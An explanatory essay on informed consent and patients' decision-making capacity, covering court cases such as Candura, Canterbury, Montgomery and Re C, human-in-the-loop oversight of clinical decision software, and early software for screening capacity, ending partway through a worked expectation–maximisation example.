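# Medical AI, informed consent and the decisions left to clinicians

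## What consent requires and what a human in the loop does

Informed consent is the voluntary authorisation of a treatment by a patient who has adequate information and is able to decide. Courts in the United States and Britain require it before doctors operate on an adult, and a patient who is able to decide may refuse even if her doctors think her reasons are poor. Hospitals also use software that estimates diagnoses, ranks treatments and talks to patients, and regulators mostly want a clinician to review its output before anyone acts on it. Consent and clinician review are both at issue when a patient refuses the treatment the software recommends and somebody doubts that she is able to decide.

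A Massachusetts court decided a case in 1978 that was similar in most respects but involved no software. Rosaria Candura was a 77-year-old widow with diabetes and gangrene in her right foot and lower leg. Surgeons had already amputated a toe and then part of the foot. In April her doctors recommended amputating the leg without delay. She agreed, then withdrew her consent on the morning of the operation. In May she agreed again and changed her mind again. She said that she had been unhappy since her husband died, that she did not want to burden her children or live in a nursing home, and that she did not believe the operation would cure her. Her daughter asked a judge for authority to consent in her place, and the judge granted it. In *Grace R. Lane vs. Rosaria Candura* (1978), the Massachusetts Appeals Court reversed that order, so the leg could not be amputated without Mrs Candura's consent.

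Of the two psychiatrists who had testified, one thought her incompetent, partly because he regarded refusing life-saving treatment as suicidal, and the other thought her competent. Both attributed their disagreement to philosophy, and the judges found no real conflict about the underlying facts. The judges also noticed that nobody had questioned her competence until she stopped agreeing with her doctors. That pattern has continued. *Decisional Capacity Determination in Patients With Cancer* cites a review of psychiatric consultations for cancer inpatients, which found that refusal of treatment was the most common reason for requesting an assessment.

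If the same patient were in a hospital today, a program might process her record, estimate an 80 per cent chance that she would benefit from amputation, and display the word "operate". She sometimes loses her train of thought and is confused about time, but she is sharp when discussing her leg. If she refused, someone would have to decide whether her refusal should stand, and it is not obvious what the 80 per cent estimate would contribute to that decision. The judges in 1978 let Mrs Candura refuse even though they accepted that refusing would very probably kill her soon, so a better forecast would hardly have changed their minds.

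### The elements of consent

The idea that the patient should make the final decision is fairly new. Appel (2024), in *Capacity, Informed Consent, and Third-Party Decision-Making*, cites a 1961 survey in which nearly 90 per cent of American physicians often or always kept cancer diagnoses from their patients. When researchers repeated the survey in 1979, nearly all physicians disclosed the diagnosis. Doctors did ask permission before that change, but they did little more than say what they were going to do and wait for the patient to nod.

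The standard modern list of what informed consent requires has five elements. The philosophers Faden and Beauchamp (1986) set it out, and then criticise it, in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*. Disclosure means that the clinician gives the patient the relevant information, and understanding means that she takes it in. Decision-making capacity ("capacity" for short) is her ability to make this decision at this time. Clinicians usually judge it by whether she can understand, appreciate, reason and express a choice. Voluntariness means that nobody coerces or manipulates her, and authorisation means that she gives permission.

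Decision-making capacity is different from legal capacity, which is a person's standing in law to make binding decisions. Courts can restrict legal capacity, sometimes in all areas of a person's life, whereas clinicians judge decision-making capacity one decision at a time. Older writing uses "competence" for both.

Faden and Beauchamp argue that people mistake this checklist for a definition of consent. A surgeon who needs an operation she has performed a thousand times can give well-informed consent without anyone disclosing anything to her. On their account, consent is authorisation, which is different from assent. A patient who goes along with the doctor's orders, much as a child submits to a headteacher's punishment, has only assented. To authorise, she has to use her own authority to give someone else permission to act, and take on some responsibility for what follows. She has to do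 this knowingly and intentionally.

They also describe a second, institutional sense of the term, in which consent is whatever satisfies the rules in force. Consent can meet one sense without meeting the other. In their example, a 19-year-old thinks hard and agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where the age of consent to surgery is 21. She has authorised the operation in every sense that matters morally, but her consent has no legal effect. It is probably more common for consent to satisfy the rules when the patient has not authorised the procedure in the moral sense. According to the encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent*, polls of American physicians found that most of them took the term to mean a signed form or a disclosure.

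Faden and Beauchamp, writing with doctors in mind, say that where a proposal came from makes no difference to whether consent is valid. So if a patient understands an operation and freely authorises it, her consent is no less valid because a program suggested the operation. Any objection to automating parts of consent must therefore rest on something other than the source of the proposal.

Consent needs all of these elements to be valid, but a refusal can bind doctors without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a capable adult who refuses safe, urgent surgery because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, with no time left to correct him. His refusal is not informed, but doctors still may not strap him to the bed and operate. Whether a refusal is binding therefore depends mainly on the patient's capacity. Even a badly informed refusal usually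 binds the doctors if the patient has capacity. Otherwise, the decision passes to her earlier written instructions or to a surrogate, a person who decides for her.

### How much a patient has to be told

Jerry Canterbury was nineteen and had pain between his shoulder blades. His neurosurgeon, William Spence, proposed a laminectomy, which removes part of a vertebra. Spence later put the risk of paralysis at about one per cent, but by Canterbury's account he did not mention it before the operation. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence told her it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Spence testified that mentioning such a risk was bad practice because it might scare patients away from surgery they needed.

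In 1972, most American courts would have asked whether doctors in the area customarily disclosed the risk. In *Canterbury v. Spence*, decided that year, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to treat custom as decisive and ordered a new trial. The court reasoned that the duty to inform exists so that patients can use their right to choose, so their need for information must determine how far the duty extends. If the profession determined it, the profession would control the choice. A doctor must therefore disclose a risk when a reasonable person in the patient's position, as far as the doctor knows or should know that position, would probably give it weight. The court did not require doctors to disclose whatever the particular patient would have found important, since a doctor could hardly guess that.

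They allowed two exceptions, for emergencies in which the patient cannot consent and for disclosures that would themselves do harm. The second exception is narrow and does not allow a doctor to withhold information just because the patient might refuse treatment.

British law adopted a similar standard much later and extended it slightly. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10 per cent risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders stick during a vaginal delivery. Her obstetrician did not tell her, reasoning that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean. Complications followed, and her son was born with serious disabilities. The UK Supreme Court ruled in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that a doctor must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant, and anything else the doctor knows, or should know,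 would matter to that particular patient.

The judges added that the importance of a risk depends on more than its percentage. The lower courts had concentrated on the chance of grave injury to the baby, which was small (about 1 in 500 for damage to the nerves of the arm). The Supreme Court also considered the prospect of a frightening emergency that would be dangerous for Mrs Montgomery herself, and compared it with a caesarean that carried very little risk for her or the baby. The judges also expected doctors to talk with their patients, a duty that a doctor does not meet by overwhelming a patient with technical detail and collecting a signature. They acknowledged the objections that consultations are short and that litigation would become less predictable, but they accepted some unpredictability as a consequence.

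The judges drew a distinction within the doctor's job that is the most helpful part of their ruling for thinking about software. Working out which risks an operation carries is a matter of medical skill, but the patient decides whether to take them and may have reasons that have nothing to do with medicine. A program could plausibly produce both of the figures in Montgomery's case, the 9–10 per cent and the 1 in 500, but nobody could have worked out from either figure what she ought to do.

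### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds: risk scores in emergency departments, which are often built in-house and unregulated; radiology tools, which regulators treat as medical devices; and general-purpose chatbots in primary care. In the paper's example, an endocrinologist sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but the program flags a probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to write down why, and she may be liable if the program was right.

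Toro-Tobon and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, then argue against the idea. This arrangement is usually called "human in the loop", but people use the term loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines it more clearly, by what would happen if the person did nothing.

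A person is in the loop when the output cannot take effect without her. Baum and Laux compare her to a gate. An example is a program that drafts a prescription and waits for a doctor to sign it. A person is on the loop when the system goes ahead by default and she can stop it or change the result, which makes her a switch. An example is a program that adjusts a drip while a nurse watches the display. The difference can look small on screen, and one widely used scale of automation puts "acts if the human approves" right next to "acts unless the human vetoes in time". But if the doctor is called away to another bed, the treatment starts under the veto rule and not under the approval rule.

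"Out of the loop" is the least clear of the three terms. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, gives the example of a robot for eye surgery whose human operator may know too little about the state of the device to step in safely. People still supervise the robot, partly by reviewing its work afterwards. Baum and Laux would call that review a form of being on the loop, because it can correct how the system behaves in future. The term is clearer if it is kept for systems whose individual outputs nobody can stop before they take effect, even if someone reviews the logs later.

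None of these terms describes how well anyone is checking. A compulsory sign-off puts a doctor in the loop even if she approves fifty cases in a morning with little checking. Baum and Laux say explicitly that a person in the right position also needs the information, ability and authority to make that position effective. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) similarly warns on its own diagram of human oversight that a human "check" is not enough.

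### Predictions, recommendations and decisions

It also matters what the person in the loop is approving. Go back to the screen in front of the patient who refuses amputation.

"80% likely to benefit" is a prediction. It is a claim about what will happen, and the hospital can test it: of a hundred patients with that score who have the operation, about eighty should turn out to have benefited. (Someone first had to decide what counts as benefit. Being alive in a year? Walking?)

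"Operate" is a recommendation, and it does not follow from the 80 per cent alone. A program that displays "operate" whenever the figure passes 70 relies on somebody's opinion about how to weigh the loss of a leg against extra years of life, and the clinician may have no way of seeing that opinion. *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing* (Parsons, 2026), an article by a physician, gives the example of two men of 68 with the same slow-growing prostate cancer and the same statistics. Over 15 years, fewer than 3 in 100 such men died of the cancer whether they chose treatment or monitoring, though it spread about twice as often in those who chose monitoring. The first man has the tumour treated because he cannot bear to live with it untreated. The second has advanced heart failure, which is far more likely to kill him, so his doctor recommends monitoring. Parsons thinks treatment is right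 for the first man and monitoring for the second, even though the prediction is the same for both.

A decision to operate commits a surgical team to cutting, and someone with the standing to permit the operation must authorise it, even if the doctor is correct about the odds. Under British professional guidance, which the UK Supreme Court quoted with approval, the doctor explains the options and may recommend one, and the patient decides. The D.C. Circuit noted that treatment without the patient's authorisation can amount to battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without permission.

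A doctor who clicks "approve" under the word "operate" adopts the program's recommendation but does not authorise the operation. On Baum and Laux's definition, the patient is also in the loop, because the operation cannot properly go ahead without her consent, which is separate from the doctor's approval. A hospital could have a conscientious clinician review every output and still operate on people who never consented.

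When someone doubts a patient's capacity, that must be judged too, because capacity determines whose authorisation counts. This judgement can also be a prediction ("90% likely to lack capacity"), a recommendation ("treat her as lacking capacity") or a decision that takes the choice away from her ("her refusal does not stand"). These categories can overlap in practice. European Union law lists predictions, recommendations and decisions as separate outputs of AI systems, but the EU's highest court has held, as Baum and Laux point out, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A capacity score that staff always followed would raise much the same worry.

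For years, the software was too inaccurate to trust, which was reason enough to keep a doctor in charge. In 2026 that reason is no longer enough on its own. Parsons describes an April 2026 study in which o1, an OpenAI model by then more than a year old, reached 78 per cent accuracy on complex published cases and did better than experienced doctors at diagnosing real emergency patients. Parsons thinks doctors are still better at working out what to do next, but any defence of human judgement based on the software's error rate gets weaker as that rate falls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that patients will one day refuse treatments that highly reliable algorithms predict they would be glad to have had. Doctors already have to respect the refusal of a Jehovah's Witness who turns down a blood transfusion, even though she may understand the odds perfectly well.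 If consent were only a way of protecting people's health, it would be difficult to say why either refusal should be respected.

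## What clinicians judge when they assess capacity

A refusal binds doctors only if the patient has capacity, so a clinician has to assess her when someone doubts that she does. Usually the doctor treating her makes the final determination, sometimes with a psychiatrist's help. Doctors judge capacity informally at every appointment, since ordinary conversation shows that most patients can follow what they hear. Barstow, Shahan and Roberts (2018), in *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice*, advise family doctors to look more closely when a patient's mental state changes suddenly, when she refuses something obviously beneficial, or when she agrees to a risky procedure without thinking about it. Doctors are less likely to worry about a patient who agrees.

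### The four abilities

In 1988 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso described four abilities a patient needs to make a treatment decision. Their method of assessing capacity is still the best known. Suppose an elderly woman has a gangrenous foot and her surgeon wants to amputate it.

Understanding is the ability to take in the relevant facts, including the alternatives and what will happen without treatment. A clinician might ask, "Can you tell me what happens if we leave the foot alone?" The patient fails if, after two plain explanations, she says the surgeon is coming to change her dressing.

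Appreciation is the ability to see that those facts apply to her. The clinician might ask, "What do you think will actually happen to you if you don't have the operation?" She would lack appreciation if she answered that gangrene kills people but her own foot is only dirty. A patient can understand the facts well and still not appreciate them. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) describes a patient who scored 29 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a common test of memory and thinking, but refused to have a breast tumour investigated because of delusional beliefs. A psychiatrist judged that she lacked capacity.

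Reasoning is the ability to use one's own values to get from the facts to a decision. Clinicians typically ask, "How are you weighing the good and bad points of the operation?" The patient fails if she accepts that the foot will kill her and says that she wants above all to stay alive, but gives staying alive as her reason for keeping the foot. An eccentric conclusion is acceptable if it follows from her reasons. Barstow and colleagues give the example of a 56-year-old man with schizophrenia and an infected leg ulcer, who hears voices, refuses treatment and says that the government is trying to kill him. They class this as poor reasoning, but it could as easily count as a failure of appreciation, and in practice the two abilities overlap.

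Expressing a choice is the simplest of the four abilities. The clinician asks, "Have you decided what you want to do?" and the patient fails if she says nothing or keeps switching between yes and no for ten minutes. Changing one's mind, as Mrs Candura did, is not in itself a failure.

American law follows this standard only in part. Appel (2023), in *The Statutory Codification of Decisional Capacity Standards*, compared the statutes of the fifty states and the District of Columbia and found that only ten require three or four of the abilities. Another 23 require two, and nine have no general statutory definition of medical capacity. In Hawaii, a patient must be able to understand the proposed treatment and to make and communicate a decision. New Mexico also requires appreciation. Under these statutes, a woman who can recite the dangers of gangrene but thinks her own foot is just dirty might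 have capacity in Hawaii but not in New Mexico.

### One decision at one time

Barstow and colleagues describe a patient who can consent to starting a new medicine but not to high-risk abdominal surgery, because the surgery involves much more information to understand and weigh.

A patient's capacity can also change from one day to the next. Delirium, a state of confusion that physical illness often causes, comes and goes over the course of a day. *Resource Document on Decisional Capacity Determinations in Consultation-Liaison Psychiatry* (Bourgeois, Tiamson-Kassab and colleagues, 2019) estimates that it affects between 11 and 42 per cent of medical inpatients at some time during their stay. Doctors should look for an infection, a drug side effect or a shortage of oxygen before they reach a conclusion about capacity, since treating the cause may restore it.

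A psychiatric diagnosis also does not determine whether a patient has capacity. Okai, Owen and colleagues (2007), in *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients*, reviewed 37 papers and found that a median of 29 per cent of patients lacked capacity, so most psychiatric inpatients could make their own treatment decisions. The proportion varies a lot by illness. Bourgeois and colleagues cite a study in which 97 per cent of patients admitted during a manic episode could not make a treatment decision, whereas depression removes capacity much less often.

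The law presumes that an adult has capacity, and anyone who claims otherwise has to prove it. Without that presumption, patients would have to pass a test before they could exercise an ordinary right. Disagreeing with the doctor is not enough to rebut the presumption. A refusal can be a good reason to check whether a patient is able to decide, but if it proved incapacity, no one could exercise the right to refuse. In the Court of Protection's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), the judge added that a capable adult does not have to justify a decision to anyone.

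### The test in England and Wales

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if, at the time of the decision, she cannot do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate her decision by any means. The cause must be an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain, which may be temporary. So a woman who cannot decide only because her son is threatening her does not lack capacity under the Act, although her consent would not be voluntary. The assessor must not infer incapacity merely from a person's age, appearance or condition. If the question goes to court, the judge decides it on the balance of probabilities, meaning whichever answer is more likely than not.

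These four are close to Appelbaum and Grisso's but not identical. Retention is added, though the patient only has to hold the information for a short time. A patient who loses her train of thought and has forgotten the conversation by supper may still have had capacity during it. Appreciation is not listed separately, so an English assessor who meets the woman with the "dirty" foot has to ask whether she understands the information or can use it.

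Assessors must also take all practicable steps to help a person decide before they treat her as unable to decide. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a patient counts as understanding if she can follow an explanation suited to her circumstances, such as one in simple language or with pictures. Other examples in the Act's official notes include making sure she is somewhere she feels comfortable and bringing in an expert to help her express her views.

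Help of this kind can change the result of an assessment. Bourgeois and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers explained three hypothetical research studies, one after another, to people with bipolar disorder. Participants in a manic state understood the first study less well than the other participants did, but by the third there was no significant difference. Surroundings may matter too. *Capacity to Give Informed Consent in Patients with Severe Mental Disorder* (Jabat, Redlich Bossy and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how well 142 people in Zurich understood consent information. Patients in secure forensic wards needed more time and simpler language than other psychiatric inpatients and still understood less, and neither diagnosis nor severity fully explained the gap. The study cannot show that the institution caused it, but when an assessor explains something only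 once, quickly and in jargon, a poor result may reflect the explanation rather than the patient's capacity.

If the patient still cannot decide, the clinicians must act in her best interests. They must consider her past and present wishes and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her decision. The Act protects a doctor from liability if he took reasonable steps to establish whether she lacked capacity and reasonably believed that she did, even if that belief was wrong.

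### The sliding scale

Assessors must also decide how much understanding or reasoning is enough. A popular answer is a sliding scale, on which riskier decisions require stronger evidence of capacity. James Drane proposed a three-level version in 1984. For a safe treatment that plainly works, the patient needs to do little more than know what is going on and agree. If the benefits are less certain, she has to understand the options. If her choice is dangerous and looks irrational to most people, she has to appreciate the consequences and give reasons that fit her own beliefs. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a similar view in *Deciding for Others* (1990) and accepted its oddest implication, that a patient may have the capacity to consent to an operation but not to refuse it.

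The case for the scale rests on how much harm a mistake could do. Little harm follows if doctors wrongly let a confused patient refuse a skin cream, but she may die if they wrongly let her refuse an amputation, so they should be surer that she has capacity before they accept that refusal. This is a reason to require better evidence of capacity, but clinicians often write as though the patient herself had to be more able. Bourgeois and colleagues, for example, write that riskier decisions need a higher degree of capacity. English judges have said something similar. In *Re T*, a 1992 case about a blood transfusion, Lord Donaldson told doctors to ask whether the patient's capacity had fallen below the level needed for a refusal of that importance.

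But accepting and refusing are two answers to the same question. The facts about the gangrenous foot are the same whichever the patient chooses, and it is hard to see how she could understand them well enough to accept but not to refuse. In practice, assessors sometimes apply a stricter test when the patient rejects medical advice, so the people she disagrees with hold her to a higher standard. Wrongly overriding her would also do serious harm, because surgeons would amputate the leg of a woman who had validly refused. Barstow and colleagues advise doctors who are still unsure after a full evaluation to err on the patient's side.

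Mellgard and Gligorov replied in 2022 that the level of scrutiny should depend on how complex a decision is, not how severe it is. Grave choices can be easy to understand. "You will probably die if you keep the leg" takes one sentence, whereas choosing among four blood-pressure drugs with different side effects may take half an hour and matter much less. Their proposal removes most of the oddity of holding consent and refusal to different standards, since the information is usually equally complex either way. But a deluded patient might then make a simple, fatal choice with little scrutiny. A compromise would be to let the stakes determine how carefully the clinician investigates, without changing what the patient has to be able to do.

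### The case of Mr C

*Re C*, the best-known English case on capacity, began in September 1993, when a 68-year-old patient's leg became swollen. The patient, C, had chronic paranoid schizophrenia and had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. The Conversation's *Meet the man who gave you the right to say no* reports that he believed he was a great doctor. He had gangrene, and a surgeon thought he would die very soon unless the leg was amputated below the knee, putting his chance of survival without the operation at 15 per cent at best. C replied that he would "rather die with two feet than live with one".

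*The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary on the judgment, describes what happened next. The surgeon scheduled the amputation for five days later, hoping that C would change his mind. The Broadmoor authorities briefly thought they could go ahead without his consent if two surgeons agreed that he lacked capacity. Two days before the operation, a solicitor visited C and established that he would not agree. By then antibiotics were helping, and the surgeon made clear that he would not operate on an unwilling patient. C agreed to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, and it worked. But the hospital refused to promise that it would never amputate, so C asked the High Court for an injunction.

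*Patient can refuse treatment* (The Independent, 1993) reports that Mr Justice Thorpe divided decision-making into three stages. The patient has to take in and retain the information, then believe it, then weigh it and make a choice. The law presumed that C, the patient, had capacity, so the judge asked whether the evidence showed that he did not.

C's own psychiatrist was certain that he could not decide. The judge rejected her evidence, partly because nobody had told her that the smaller operation had reduced the danger. He thought her belief that C was about to die had affected her view of C's mind. An outside forensic psychiatrist thought the illness had reduced C's capacity without removing it. C had delusions of persecution, but there was no sign that he blamed the people treating him for the condition of his foot. The surgeon had known many patients refuse amputations and saw nothing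 unusual in C's refusal. He added that the amputation itself carried a 15 per cent risk of death. C also gave evidence. He was happy to follow medical advice on everything else, and the judge thought his objection to losing the leg was sincere.

Thorpe found C capable and granted the injunction. The most important fact was that C's delusions, as far as anyone could tell, had nothing to do with his refusal. He was more obviously ill than the Lausanne patient with the breast tumour, who scored almost perfectly on a test of thinking, but she refused because of her delusions and he refused for ordinary reasons. It also mattered that the one expert who thought C incapable was working from an outdated estimate of the risk.

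The second stage is the weak point. The outside psychiatrist thought that C had taken in the information without really believing it or being able to evaluate it, and he could not tell whether illness or ordinary conviction explained this. Thorpe was satisfied that C believed it "in his own way", but a judge with a stricter idea of belief could have reached the opposite decision on the same evidence. C survived the episode, as he had expected, although this does not prove that the surgeon's 15 per cent estimate was wrong.

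The decision was unusual at the time. *The Right to Choose* notes that in every comparable English case since 1989, the court had found that the patient lacked capacity or overridden her refusal. BioEdge's *UK woman wins right to refuse life-saving amputation* reports a later case in which a judge also upheld the refusal of a patient, a 62-year-old woman with paranoid schizophrenia and a gangrenous leg.

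### How well clinicians do

Psychiatrists disagreed about both C and Mrs Candura, but cases reach court because they are hard. *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients* (Cairns, Maddock and colleagues, 2005) measured agreement about more ordinary patients. Two interviewers saw each of 55 inpatients separately, one to seven days apart, and each decided whether the patient had capacity. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.82, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Four senior clinicians who read transcripts of the interviews agreed about equally well.

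These assessors used the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), an interview that Grisso and Appelbaum designed around the four abilities. The clinician explains the patient's own condition and treatment, asks her to restate the facts in her own words, and scores each ability separately. The interview takes 20 to 25 minutes. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* describes a test in which three consultant psychiatrists rated 39 inpatients and gave almost identical scores (correlations ranged from 0.96 to 1). Doctors without a structured method can agree much less often, and their agreement about dementia patients has been close to chance.

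Raters can agree about a patient's capacity and still be wrong. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a review of the psychiatric and legal literature, criticises the MacCAT-T for measuring mainly intellectual abilities and leaving out the role of emotion in decisions. A patient whose despair has changed what she cares about might score well on it.

Clinicians on general wards make a different mistake, which is to overlook incapacity altogether. Barstow and colleagues report that about 26 per cent of medical inpatients lack capacity and that, across eight studies, doctors identified only 42 per cent of the patients who did. Fassassi and colleagues looked at this closely in Lausanne. Of 195 patients newly admitted to a medical ward, 38 were unconscious or so impaired that nobody could have missed it. A senior psychiatrist interviewed the other 157 and judged that 14 of them lacked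 capacity. The percentages in the paper work out as follows:

| Who or what judged | Incapable patients found, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Residents (junior doctors) | 5 |
| Nurses | 7 |
| Chief residents | 8 |
| Majority of the three | 11 |
| The hospital's recommended questionnaire | 5 |

The majority also flagged about eight patients whom the psychiatrist thought capable, and the questionnaire flagged twelve. Structured tools therefore vary in usefulness. Barstow and colleagues prefer the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, which asks about the patient's actual decision. In a large validation study, a result pointing to incapacity was 8.5 times as common among patients who lacked capacity as among those who had it.

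Fourteen patients is a small number, and the Lausanne team compared everyone with a single psychiatrist. Larger studies have a similar problem, because there is no blood test for capacity and researchers can only check one human judgement against another. Software that estimates capacity has to be checked in the same way.

Some of the variation comes from the assessors. A 2015 survey of physicians by Hermann and colleagues found some connection between their personal values and how far they let risk raise the standard for capacity. Race may also affect who gets assessed. In 2023, Garrett and colleagues reported racial disparities in requests for psychiatric capacity consultations. Nasr, Grant and colleagues (2025) write in *Bias in Assessing Decision-making Capacity in Patients with Serious Mental Illness* that, among patients with serious mental illness, clinicians are more likely to find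 Black and Hispanic patients incapable than white patients. Their paper is a review with invented cases, so the claim is only as strong as the studies it relies on. One of the cases shows how the error could happen. A Black man in a manic episode refuses medicine because he knows from taking it before that it makes him sluggish. His doctor declares him incapable because of his symptoms and his record of stopping treatment, and never asks whether he understands the risks.

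### Assessment as an intervention

Mirza and Appel (2023), in *Capacity Reconceptualized*, argue that doctors should often assess fewer patients, because an assessment is an intervention with side effects. They call it a "capacity challenge". A psychiatrist the patient has never met questions whether she is fit to run her own life, while she is ill and frightened. She may trust her doctors less afterwards and become less willing to accept the treatment that prompted the assessment. If the experience humiliated her, she may give in to her doctors next time just to avoid another assessment.

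A patient cannot properly consent to the capacity assessment itself, because refusing it counts as failing it. If she declines to take part, she has not expressed a choice, which is one of the four abilities being assessed.

Mirza and Appel recommend that doctors weigh these harms before asking for an assessment, particularly if the patient will accept a second-best treatment, as C did. They want the people who already know the patient to explore her capacity during ordinary care, with a formal consultation as a last resort. They would also drop assessments that cannot affect what happens to the patient. If a patient refuses a routine scan after bone surgery and nobody would sedate or restrain her to get it, the scan will not happen whether or not she has capacity.

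*End-of-life decision-making capacity in an elderly patient with schizophrenia and terminal cancer* (Kotze and Roos, 2020) describes a 72-year-old woman whose capacity was assessed twice. Before she had cancer, an independent psychiatrist assessed her for a research project and found that she could not make decisions about end-of-life care. After the diagnosis, her own psychiatrist thought that she could. The assessments took place at different times, and the first involved a hypothetical illness, so both may have been right. Her doctors did not need to resolve the disagreement, because they had no treatment that they wanted to impose on her.

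Mirza and Appel argue mostly from what is likely to upset patients and do not measure how often it does. Fewer assessments could also mean that doctors overlook even more people who lack capacity. The two concerns may mostly apply to different patients, since doctors tend to challenge those who refuse and presume capacity in those who agree. They are therefore likely to miss a confused patient who agrees to everything.

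The rule about pointless assessments is also harder to apply than the example of the scan suggests. C's surgeon had already said he would not amputate without consent, so a finding about C's capacity could not have changed anything that week. Thorpe still made a finding, and extended the injunction to the future, because the surgeon might leave or C might end up in another hospital.

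## What software that estimates capacity has been shown to do

Doctors overlook many patients who lack capacity, and they put other patients through assessments that change nothing. In *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity*, MacIntyre, Cockerill, Mirza and Appel (2023) suggested that software could help with both problems. Mirza and Appel wanted doctors to assess fewer patients, which fits their support for software that would reduce the number of assessments.

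The simplest proposed use is screening. A program would use patients' records to sort them into high, medium and low risk of lacking capacity, and doctors would look more closely at the high-risk patients. A program could also sort referrals. When a ward asks a psychiatrist to assess someone, the program would compare the request with earlier ones and might show her that in nearly all similar cases the assessment made no difference, either because the patient had capacity or because his choice matched his written instructions. She could then ask the ward whether it needs the assessment. Software might also show an assessor which biases had affected clinicians in similar cases. And it might help identify why a patient is struggling. If the likely trouble is that nobody explained the operation properly, the assessor should start by explaining it again.

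MacIntyre and colleagues tested none of these proposals. They argued that software does not need to perform as well to be useful in assessing capacity as it does in reading chest X-rays, because even well-trained people find capacity hard to judge. But they thought software was unlikely to replace doctors any time soon. Several teams published relevant results in the summer of 2026, mostly on screening or second opinions. Nobody seems to have tested a program that sorts referrals or exposes bias.

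### No answer key

Researchers can check software that estimates capacity only against other people's judgements, whereas they can use biopsy results to check a program that reads mammograms. MacIntyre and colleagues point out that the usual criteria for capacity came from legal standards and that nobody has calibrated them against an independent fact about the patient. Without that independent check, they write, nobody can determine whether a particular assessment was valid.

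According to *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent in mental health*, the manual for the MacCAT-T, the structured interview built around the four abilities, gives neither a total score nor a pass mark, although researchers have proposed some cut-offs. A clinician still has to decide whether a score of 2 out of 4 for appreciation is high enough.

A test that treats human judgements as the correct answers can only show how closely a program matches those judgements. If clinicians find Black patients incapable too often, a program that matches them perfectly will do the same, and the test will count every repeated mistake as correct. This makes it hard to use software to expose biased findings of incapacity. Biased referrals are easier to expose, because a hospital only has to compare how often its wards request assessments for Black and white patients with similar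 records.

Some people think that trying to estimate capacity with software is misconceived. *Testamentary capacity assessment in dementia using artificial intelligence*, an article about the capacity to make a will, describes the view that incapacity is a legal and ethical idea as well as a clinical one, and that the test for it changes with the decision, so it can't easily be expressed in the mathematical form that software needs. The article also suggests that software could instead analyse the explanations that human assessors give. Such a program might pick out a psychiatrist's report that never mentions whether the patient understood the risks, even if nobody knew whether the patient really had capacity.

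### Flagging older patients in the emergency department

Sandlin, Arze and colleagues (2026) built a screening program much like the one MacIntyre and colleagues had in mind, using the records of 51,195 patients aged 65 or over who went to a Boston hospital's emergency department between 2008 and 2019. They describe it in *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients*.

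To make an answer key, three clinicians each read the records of 2,000 of these patients and judged, without meeting them, whether they had capacity. All three agreed that 335 patients lacked it and that 373 had it. They classed the other 1,292 (64.6 per cent) as "uncertain", because the record contained too little information or because they disagreed. MacIntyre and colleagues had hoped that software would easily pick out the patients who clearly do or clearly do not have capacity. If it relied on the record alone, someone would still need to talk to about two patients in three.

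The program starts from a set of crude rules and was not trained on these labels. Each rule uses one kind of information: the patient's vital signs, how urgent the case seemed at triage, how the patient arrived, or the brief note of why they came, which ChatGPT sorted into categories. A rule returns +1 if the information suggests that the patient lacks capacity, −1 if it suggests that they have it, and 0 if it suggests neither. The rules are often wrong. Of the patients the three clinicians judged to lack capacity, 73 per cent had come by ambulance, but so had 34 per cent of those they judged to have it.

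A method called expectation–maximisation then works out how far to trust each rule. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the program starts by assuming that 20 per cent of patients lack capacity. It assumes that an ambulance rule votes +1 for 70 per cent of the patients who lack capacity and 30 per cent of those who have it, and that a complaint rule does so for 80 per cent and 10 per cent. If both rules vote +1 for a patient, the probability that she lacks capacity is

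(0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.82.

If the ambulance rule votes +1 and the complaint rule votes −1, the probability is about 0.11. Calculating these probabilities is the expectation step. In the maximisation step, the program treats them as fractions of patients, so the first patient counts as 0.82 of a person who lacks capacity and 0.18 of a person who has it. It recounts how often each rule voted +1 in the two groups, which gives new figures to replace the 20, 70, 30, 80 and 10 per cent. Then it recalculates every patient's probability from the new figures and repeats both steps until the figures barely change.

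The program does not need records of which patients lack capacity, which is useful because hospitals seldom keep them. But the method only finds the two groups that best explain the rules' votes, and those groups may not be the patients with and without capacity. Very ill patients also tend to arrive by ambulance and be seen first, so the program may partly be sorting patients by how ill they are. The multiplication also assumes that the rules make their mistakes independently. Sandlin and colleagues found only modest correlations between the votes.

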